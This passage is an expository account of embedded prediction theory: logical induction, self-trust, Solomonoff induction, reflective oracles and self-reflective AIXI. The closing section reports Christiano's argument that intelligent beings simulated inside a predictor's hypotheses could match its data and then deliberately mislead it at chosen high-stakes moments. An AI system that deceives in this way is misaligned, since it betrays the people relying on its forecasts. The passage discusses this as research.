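As with the forecasts that alternated between 50.01 and 49.99 percent, the prices are calibrated only for continuous tests. Every sentence priced at 79.99 cents is true and every one priced at 80.01 cents is false. Traders can't use this difference, because their orders must vary continuously with the price, and the algorithm sets each day's prices after seeing the formulas for that day's orders. A trader can write a formula that responds more sharply to the price, but the algorithm can then choose the price more finely. The algorithm approximates a fixed point at which the traders' orders balance, although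 the sentence itself still has no fixed point.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with a friend who has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will assign this same claim a probability below 80 percent. Becoming confident in the claim gives you a reason to doubt it, because your probability is then less likely to be below 80 percent. Your probability ends up so close to 80 percent that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

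The paradox disappears after day n because the price on that day is then fixed, and anyone can check it by calculation. Once the theorem prover has checked it, later prices of the nth sentence go to $0 or $1.

Other statements about the current prices cause fewer problems. A logical inductor eventually assigns a probability near 1 to the statement that one of its prices is in a given range if the price is clearly inside the range, and near 0 if it is clearly outside. The theorem guarantees nothing near the edges of the range, which is where the prices of the paradoxical sentences stay.

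### Trusting later prices

A logical inductor can also assign prices to statements about its own future prices. One theorem shows that the difference between its current price for a sentence and its current expectation of that sentence's price on a chosen later day goes to zero over time. If it can predict that the price will rise to 90 cents, today's price should be near 90 cents. Like the reflection principle, this theorem relates present probabilities to future ones. Here the probabilities may change just because the inductor has had more time to compute, even if it has observed nothing new.

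The self-trust theorem is more specific. Roughly, it states that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p,

with an error that goes to zero over time. Suppose a logical inductor now prices a conjecture at 20 cents. If we ask for its probability on the supposition that its later price will be above 95 cents, the answer should be at least about 95 percent. It treats a high later price as a sign that the conjecture is true.

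The exact theorem replaces the condition "above p" with a gradual cutoff, because trusting the exact later price would be a mistake. Let φ be the sentence "the price of φ on the later day will be below 50 cents". If that price is exactly 50 cents, φ is false, so today's probability for φ on that supposition should be 0, but the reflection principle would require 50 percent. If we suppose only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, a logical inductor assigns φ a probability of roughly 50 percent, which is reasonable because it can't predict which side of 50 cents the price will be on.

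Like the reflection principle, self-trust doesn't connect the prices with the facts, but the calibration theorems do.

### How much do the guarantees promise?

All these results concern the long run, and the logical induction criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. We could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence of prices would still satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that people can disagree about how well their algorithm achieves properties that hold only in the limit.

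There is no computable bound on how long a theorem's price takes to get close to $1. Suppose a program could tell us, for any provable sentence and any margin, the day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1. We could then find out whether any sentence was provable, which is impossible for a theory rich enough to describe computer programs. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a day when the price was outside a margin after the program said it would stay within it. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence stays below $1 even in the limit and so would eventually violate one of the program's bounds.

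The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It searches for each day's prices by trying possible sets one at a time and checking each against every assignment of true and false to the sentences being traded. With 100 sentences there are about 10³⁰ assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also has no method for deciding which questions are worth thinking about. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) turns from beliefs to a wider theory of rationality for reasoners with limited computing power.

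A more basic limitation for an embedded predictor is that the criterion doesn't take into account whether a forecast is actually made. It treats prices as values of a mathematical function, which exist whether or not anyone builds a machine to calculate them or asks it a question. A computer powered by the local grid can print prices only when the grid is up, but the theorems average over every day's prices, including those the computer never prints.

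The choice of questions can affect calibration even in pure mathematics. Suppose a logical inductor prices 100 conjectures at 80 cents each, and 80 of them are true. A mathematician first works on all of them, proving 60 of the true ones and refuting 5 of the false ones. She then asks the inductor about the remaining 35, of which 20, or 57 percent, are true. The inductor's prices are calibrated over all 100 conjectures but not over the 35 she asks about.

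The fact that she is asking is evidence about the answer, just as the scientist's presence at the observatory is. The theorems would cover her questions only if a polynomial-time rule could pick them out in advance. Her failed attempts may involve far more calculation than any trader can do, in which case the inductor cannot account for them unless she tells it about them.

Another weakness is that unbiasedness holds only infinitely often. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, obtains stronger results for a more powerful predictor, which can query an idealised device about programs that use the same device. The paper derives weighted unbiasedness and a form of calibration on every sequence of outcomes.

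## Solomonoff induction when the predictor is one of its own hypotheses

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, considers every hypothesis that a computer could run. It predicts extremely well if the true process is one of these hypotheses, but a world that contains the predictor is not one of them. Logical induction only requires prices that no fast trader can exploit, and doesn't look for a correct hypothesis.

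### A mixture of all programs

Suppose a computer reads a program as a string of 0s and 1s, each chosen by a fair coin toss, and prints another string of bits. Let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with the string x. A particular 20-bit program comes up about once in a million tries and a particular 40-bit program about once in a trillion, so simple explanations of x contribute far more to M(x) than complicated ones. Programs can also use some of the coin tosses as random input, so M covers random processes as well as fixed sequences.

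After seeing x, the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1 is

M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x),

where x1 means x followed by a 1.

If a program of k bits generates data with distribution μ, then M(x) is at least 2⁻ᵏμ(x) for every string x, because the coin tosses have a 2⁻ᵏ chance of beginning with that program. This property, called dominance, implies the log(1/w) bound on a Bayesian's loss, with weight w = 2⁻ᵏ. The predictor therefore loses at most k bits to the true process over an infinite sequence, so it must eventually forecast about as well. Solomonoff proved that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities, with probability one, whenever the true process is computable.

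### Why the predictor is missing from the list

No program can calculate the predictor's forecasts. If one could, a slightly longer program could calculate each forecast and print whichever bit was less likely, as the counterpredictive machine does. Its output would be a computable sequence, so the predictor should learn it, yet the predictor would never give the correct next bit more than a 50 percent chance.

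A program can still approximate these probabilities by running all programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that have printed x so far. The total approaches M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x later. Quantities that a program can approximate without a known bound on the error are called limit computable.

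A world in which a Solomonoff predictor makes forecasts and people act on them is therefore not computable either, so no hypothesis on the predictor's list describes it. More powerful hypotheses don't solve the problem. An oracle is a device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a program will ever stop. Letting all the hypotheses use an oracle expands the list, but Kusum notes that the best predictor for the new list is again too powerful to be on it. This happens with every oracle that gives fixed answers.

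Realizability is hard to achieve even for small lists. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein consider two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and to defect from then on. The best response to these beliefs is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's strategy is on the other's list. But if we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, to the lists, the best response is no longer on them.

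### Copied bits

Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn even the simple part of a sequence when none of its hypotheses is correct. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, study sequences such as 00 11 11 00 11, in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. They prove that the predictor can fail to predict the even bits if someone uses its forecasts to choose the odd bits.

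The failure comes from programs that print x and then halt or run forever without printing more. Because of these programs, M(0 | x) and M(1 | x) add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the sequence ends after x. Lattimore and colleagues construct strings after which this remainder is close to 1.

To build such a string, we start with the empty string and run all programs for longer and longer. Whenever the weight of one continuation of the current string passes 2⁻²⁰, we add the opposite bit. Each step discards more than 2⁻²⁰ of the total weight, so there are at most about a million steps. After the last one, neither continuation has a weight above 2⁻²⁰. But the string has a much larger weight, because this procedure is a short program that prints it and then runs forever without printing anything else. The only number the program needs is 20, which takes about 9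 bits to specify. So, up to a constant factor, the predictor gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance that another bit will follow. Replacing 20 with larger numbers makes the chance as small as we like.

Lattimore and colleagues join many such strings and write every bit twice. A program that stops after some bit of the original sequence becomes one that stops halfway through a pair. So at infinitely many even positions, the forecast for the copied bit falls short of 100 percent by at least some fixed amount.

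The remedy is to divide each bit's probability by the probability that there is a next bit. Suppose the predictor gives a 30 percent chance to the copied bit, 0.1 percent to the opposite bit and 69.9 percent to the sequence ending. Normalising raises the forecast for the copied bit to 0.300/0.301, or 99.7 percent. Normalisation resembles the forecasting condition, since nobody can check a forecast of the next bit unless there is one. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised predictor learns every rule of this kind, provided a program can compute both when the rule applies and what it predicts. They had expected normalisation to make no difference, as in earlier results on Solomonoff induction. They left open whether the normalised predictor also learns random rules, such as "each even bit copies the one before it with probability 70 percent".

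### When the free bits are the agent's own actions

For an embedded agent, the unpredictable odd bits could be its own actions. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with planning, but it treats its actions as inputs from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct change to AIXI, which is to apply Solomonoff induction to a single sequence containing both actions and observations. They call the result joint AIXI.

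In the test environment, which is nearly the simplest possible, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and then receives a reward equal to its choice. The result about copied bits applies here, so for some sequences of actions, the probability that the joint predictor gives to the correct reward falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often. The probability it gives to the whole series of correct rewards therefore goes to zero, while AIXI's own predictor keeps that probability above a fixed positive number.

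Normalisation helps here too, since Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised joint predictor learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. Joint AIXI is too powerful to be one of its own hypotheses, so their negative result treats the actions as if an opponent chose them. Nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself, or whether the positive result extends to environments that involve chance.

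### Oracles that answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* makes it possible for a predictor to be on its own list. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle that answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. Each question names a machine and a threshold p, and asks whether the machine prints 1 with a probability above p. If the machine always halts and prints 0 or 1, the rules are:

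- If the probability is above p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If it is below p, the oracle always answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of yes.

A machine could ask whether its own chance of printing 1 is above one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The table shows what follows from different chances of a yes.

| Chance of a yes | Chance that the machine prints 1 | What the rules require |
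|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Always no |
| 70% | 30% | Always no |
| 50% | 50% | Any chance of yes |
| 20% | 80% | Always yes |
| 0% | 100% | Always yes |

Only the middle row is consistent, so the oracle answers yes half the time and the machine prints 1 half the time. If the threshold is 80 percent instead, the oracle must answer yes 20 percent of the time, and the machine prints 1 with probability 80 percent. A logical inductor's prices for a sentence about its own price approach the same figure but must stay slightly off it. Here 80 percent is exactly right because the machine's output is random.

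The machine still does the opposite of every answer it receives. The answers aren't wrong, because each one is about a probability, and the rules allow either answer when that probability is exactly one half. Every question also gets a fresh random answer, so a second machine can't learn the first one's answer by asking the same question. Ismael's box could defeat a forecaster by reading the number she had already drawn, but a machine in this framework can read only its own answers.

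Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. They consider two lists of numbers, the oracle's chances of answering yes and the machines' chances of printing 1. Each list restricts the other, and the theorem guarantees that some pair of lists meets both sets of restrictions. The threshold rule in the section on counterpredictive machines had no fixed point because it jumped at one half. The oracle's rule avoids such a jump by allowing any chance of answering yes, from 0 to 100 percent, at the threshold.

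More than one oracle can be consistent. If a machine prints 1 after a yes and 0 after a no, a 0, 50 or 100 percent chance of printing 1 satisfies the rules. Fallenstein and colleagues show that each Nash equilibrium of a game, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, corresponds to some reflective oracle. As with the bank run, being correct doesn't determine which self-consistent answer occurs.

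The 2015 proof didn't explain how to find an oracle, but Leike and colleagues gave a procedure a year later. It starts with rough answers to the first few questions and tests them by running the machines for a limited number of steps. It then adds more questions, finer probabilities and longer runs, going back to try other answers if it reaches a dead end. The early answers eventually stop changing, so the oracle is limit computable, though nobody can tell when a given answer has become final. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor made the proofs more rigorous and extended them beyond two symbols in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

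A reflective oracle cannot determine in general whether a program halts. Leike and colleagues show that if it could, a machine could calculate the oracle's chance of answering yes to a question about that machine and then do the opposite with certainty, which is the original paradox.

### A predictor on its own list

If a machine sometimes runs forever, the oracle can choose how to split the leftover probability between the outputs 0 and 1. Suppose a machine prints 1 with probability 30 percent, prints 0 with probability 50 percent and otherwise never finishes. The oracle may treat the machine's probability of printing 1 as any number from 30 to 50 percent, as long as it always uses the same one. Every machine's probabilities then add up to 1, which removes the missing probability that caused trouble with copied bits.

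Any machine can find each of these probabilities by repeated halving. It checks whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. If the probability equals a threshold, the answer is random, but either answer is safe because the probability is an endpoint of both halves.

Kusum starts from the class of all distributions that machines with a reflective oracle can produce, and gives each a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of its shortest description in bits. The predictor for this class dominates every member, as Solomonoff's does for its own class. Because a machine with the oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts, the predictor is also a member of its class, which Solomonoff's is not. A world that contains this predictor and reacts to its forecasts can therefore be one of its hypotheses.

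A simplified example shows how the predictor handles a world that acts against its forecasts. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the predictor's forecast for an event is above 50 percent, and makes the event happen only if the answer is no. The predictor has learned enough to assign a weight of 90 percent to the hypothesis that the world is this machine, and its other hypotheses give the event an average chance of 30 percent.

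The forecast has to be exactly 50 percent. If it were lower, the first hypothesis would make the event certain, and the weighted average would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 93 percent. If it were higher, the first hypothesis would make the event impossible, and the average would be 3 percent. At 50 percent, the oracle answers at random. For the average to equal 50 percent, the event has to happen with probability 52.2 percent, since 0.9 × 0.522 + 0.03 ≈ 0.5. The forecast is therefore 2.2 points too low, and this gap closes as the weight of the correct hypothesis approaches 100 percent.

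### Rules that cover only part of the world

The example assumes that the true process is in the class. Kusum's main theorem requires only that the true process follow some rule, which Kusum calls an incomplete model, that may leave most of the world unexplained. The rule sets computable lower and upper limits on the probability of the next bit after each possible history. If each bit at an even position copies the bit before it, both limits at even positions equal the preceding bit. At odd positions the limits are 0 and 1, so the rule doesn't constrain the probability.

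Let dₜ be the distance from the predictor's forecast at time t to the permitted range, or zero if the forecast is inside it. For every process that obeys the limits, computable or not,

E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ 0.35 × (K + C),

where K is the number of bits needed to describe the limits, C is a constant that depends only on the predictor and the coding, and 0.35 is half the natural logarithm of 2, rounded up. An infinite sum can be finite only if its terms go to zero, so the forecasts approach the permitted range with probability one.

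The proof compares the predictor with a rival that corrects it. The rival copies any forecast inside the range and replaces any other forecast with the nearest limit. Suppose the forecast is 50 percent and the range is 70 to 90 percent, so the rival forecasts 70 percent. The rival's expected logarithmic loss is smaller by 0.082 if the true probability is 70 percent, and by 0.25 if it is 90 percent. In general, the rival gains at least 2dₜ² on average, where dₜ is the distance from the forecast to the range. A program can compute the rival from the predictor's forecasts and the limits, so the rival belongs to the class. Dominance therefore bounds the rival's total gain, which bounds the sum of the squared distances.

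This argument fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction. A rival that corrects the predictor's forecasts needs them as input, and nothing in the hypothesis class can compute them. With a reflective oracle, the class includes any rival that a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts.

The reflective predictor therefore learns to predict the copied bits on every sequence that contains them, including sequences built from its own forecasts. It also learns the random rules that Lattimore and colleagues had asked about, though their question about ordinary Solomonoff induction remains open. In a classification task, for example, such a rule might give the probability of each label for a picture without specifying which pictures come next. Kosoy had already constructed a forecaster that converges to a broader kind of incomplete model. Kusum's theorem puts a limit on the total error of the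 Solomonoff-style predictor itself. An appendix extends the theorem to events such as "at least three of the next ten bits will be 1", with a limit roughly ten times as large.

Kusum also shows that some predictor's forecasts contain enough information to reconstruct every hypothesis in the class. This predictor stores each hypothesis's probabilities in its forecasts for particular histories. For example, it records a probability p as a forecast of 1/3 + p/3, so 0.6 becomes about 0.533, and a program can recover p by multiplying the forecast by 3 and subtracting 1. At most one of these altered forecasts comes up on any sequence, so the predictor gives every string at least a third of the probability that the original predictor gave it.

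### Calibration on every sequence

Kusum's calibration theorem drops even the assumption of a partial rule. It holds for every infinite sequence of bits, whatever produced it. Let pₜ be the forecast and aₜ the outcome at time t. An examiner gives each case a weight w(pₜ) between 0 and 1, and W is the total weight so far. If W grows without limit, the weighted average error,

(1/W) Σ w(pₜ)(aₜ − pₜ),

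converges to zero.

The proof turns a betting strategy into a rival hypothesis. Suppose a gambler thinks that the predictor's 80 percent forecasts are too high. He starts with £1 and bets 2 percent of his money against each of these events at the predictor's odds, so he loses 2 percent if the event happens and gains 8 percent if it doesn't. The bet is fair if the forecast is right, because 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 1.08 = 1.

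The two products in that sum, 0.784 and 0.216, are also a pair of probabilities. A rival could forecast 78.4 percent whenever the predictor forecasts 80 percent, and otherwise agree with it. The probability it assigns to any sequence would then be the predictor's probability multiplied by the gambler's wealth after that sequence. The rival is computable from the predictor's forecasts, so it belongs to the class, and dominance ensures that the gambler's wealth never exceeds a fixed limit. If the rival takes 100 bits to describe, including the constant, that limit is £2¹⁰⁰.

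If only 70 percent of these events happen, the gambler's money grows by about 0.9 percent per bet on average, and he would pass his limit after about 7,750 bets. So the predictor can't keep making 80 percent forecasts that come true 70 percent of the time.

For the general case, let y be the size of the stake (0.1 in this example) and A the logarithm of the gambler's limit. Using the inequality log(1 + v) ≥ v − v² for small v, Kusum shows that the weighted average error is at most

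A/(yW) + y.

The same argument with a bet in the other direction limits errors of the opposite sign. If A is 69, y is 0.01 and W is a million, the average error is at most 1.7 percentage points. As W grows, the first term goes to zero, which leaves only y. Because a gambler could have chosen any y above zero, the average error must converge to zero.

To get calibration from this, the examiner uses a window with sloping edges, as with logical inductors. If the total weight of the forecasts in a window from 79 to 81 percent grows without limit, the weighted share of events that happen eventually stays as close as we like to that range.

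The theorem has several conditions:

- A program must be able to compute the weight from ever better approximations to the forecast. This makes the weight continuous, since no approximation can settle whether a forecast is exactly 50 percent.
- The total weight must grow without limit, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a probability that the predictor uses only a few times.
- The predictor must see each outcome before its next forecast.

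The last condition explains much of the improvement on logical induction. When feedback is slow, logical induction guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero. In Kusum's theorem the weight depends only on the forecast, but the same proof works if the weight also depends on earlier outcomes through a computable rule. The proof would then also cover an examiner who checks only the days after rain.

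The theorem also applies to a machine that reads the exact forecast and follows the threshold rule. No machine with a reflective oracle can do this, because it gets a random answer at exactly 50 percent, but the theorem covers every sequence. The forecasts converge to the threshold, as a logical inductor's prices do for a sentence about its own price, and the event happens half the time. Foster and Hart's deterministic method was designed to be calibrated in this sense, whereas the reflective predictor achieves this calibration by ordinary Bayesian updating.

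### The reflective universal inductor

When a machine may never finish, a reflective oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily, and these arbitrary amounts become part of the predictor's mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions only about the forecasts of a universal mixture, which covers all machines that can consult this oracle, subject to a limit on their questions. This definition is circular, so the paper has to prove that a consistent solution exists.

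| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the questions | The output of any machine with the oracle | The forecasts of one universal mixture |
| Machines that never finish | The oracle assigns their missing probability to 0 or 1 | The mixture leaves the missing probability out |
| Starting weights | Different agents can use different ones | All agents share the same ones |
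| Questions per printed bit | No limit | A limit that the machine computes beforehand |
| Planning | Any number of steps ahead, including infinitely many | A fixed number of steps ahead |

The new construction is closer to Solomonoff's original idea, which also leaves out programs that print nothing more. It also resembles practical machine learning, where a system consults one trained model instead of making queries about arbitrary programs. Meulemans and colleagues note that, despite the arbitrary amounts, the reflective-oracle predictor still converges to accurate forecasts and the usual limits on its loss still hold if the true environment never gets stuck. They present the inductor as an alternative with its own drawbacks, and hope that later work will combine the advantages of both.

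This work mainly concerns agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. If such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, its choice is evidence about what the copy will do, so it expects that if it cooperates, the copy will too.

### An agent that doubts itself

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, builds a similar agent, called self-reflective AIXI, from the reflective version of Solomonoff induction. The agent uses a single predictor for both its actions and its observations, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward. It plans only one step ahead and uses its predictor to estimate what it will do after that.

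Self-reflective AIXI has an advantage over AIXI when something can interfere with the agent. Suppose a robot is cleaning up after a nuclear accident, and radiation in one room flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI assumes that it will carry out its plans, so it would keep going back into the room, planning to behave properly each time. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that it tends to misbehave there, because it also predicts its own actions.

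Wyeth shows that a predictor with separate beliefs about the agent and the environment gives every history the same probability, up to a constant factor, as one with joint beliefs about both. So an agent that doesn't start out believing it is part of the world can learn that it is, and vice versa.

The disadvantage is that the agent may not trust itself. In an example Wyeth credits to a colleague, an agent on an island could easily swim to a better one. But if it thinks it might choose to sink once it is in the water, it may never jump in, and so never find out that it would have swum. Its forecast of sinking doesn't hurt its calibration, because it never enters the water. The doctor who avoided a treatment because of a false forecast had the same problem.

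Wyeth's main theorem was meant to show that enough self-trust solves this. It states that in a deterministic environment, an agent that is nearly certain it will keep following the same rule gets close to the highest possible reward. But he later added a note that the theorem is "currently broken" and that he doesn't think it is true as stated. The proof assumes that the agent correctly values actions it wouldn't take, but the agent may undervalue them. It could be right about everything it will do and still be wrong about how well it would do after jumping in. Wyeth thinks that a special kind of reflective oracle, which favours cooperation, might repair the proof. An earlier proof for a similar agent relied on an assumption that rules out this mistake, but Meulemans and colleagues show that the assumption fails for Solomonoff mixtures.

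### Mistakes at chosen moments

Kusum's theorem on incomplete models limits the total error but not when the errors happen. If K + C is 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts more than 10 percentage points outside the permitted range is at most about 3,470, and for 50 points it is at most about 139. These errors could come at the start, while the predictor is still learning, or a billion steps later, and they could fall on the only forecasts that matter to anyone.

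Late mistakes can happen because a false hypothesis loses weight only when it predicts worse than the true one. Suppose the true process takes 50 bits to describe, and a simpler hypothesis of 40 bits agrees with it until some distant moment. The simpler one starts with 1,024 times as much weight and keeps that lead for as long as the two agree. When they differ, the predictor gives the correct outcome a probability of about 0.1 percent. This mistake adds about 10 bits to its log loss, which is well within its limit, and the false hypothesis is then ruled out. Calibration allows even more mistakes, because a few hundred bad forecasts barely change an average over billions, and even infinitely many don't change the long-run average if they are rare enough.

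In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings simulated by some hypotheses might deliberately choose when those hypotheses make wrong predictions. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them and work out that people elsewhere make decisions using Solomonoff induction. The beings could then make their universe print a sequence that matches those people's data except when a forecast is important. Because the beings choose the moment, the program doesn't need extra bits to specify it. The main reply is that the program still needs extra bits to locate the beings' message in their universe, and that the beings would have to guess which of countless sequences to imitate. A direct description of the data might therefore be shorter and carry more weight. But a direct description also has to locate the data within a universe, and nobody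 knows how to calculate which is shorter.
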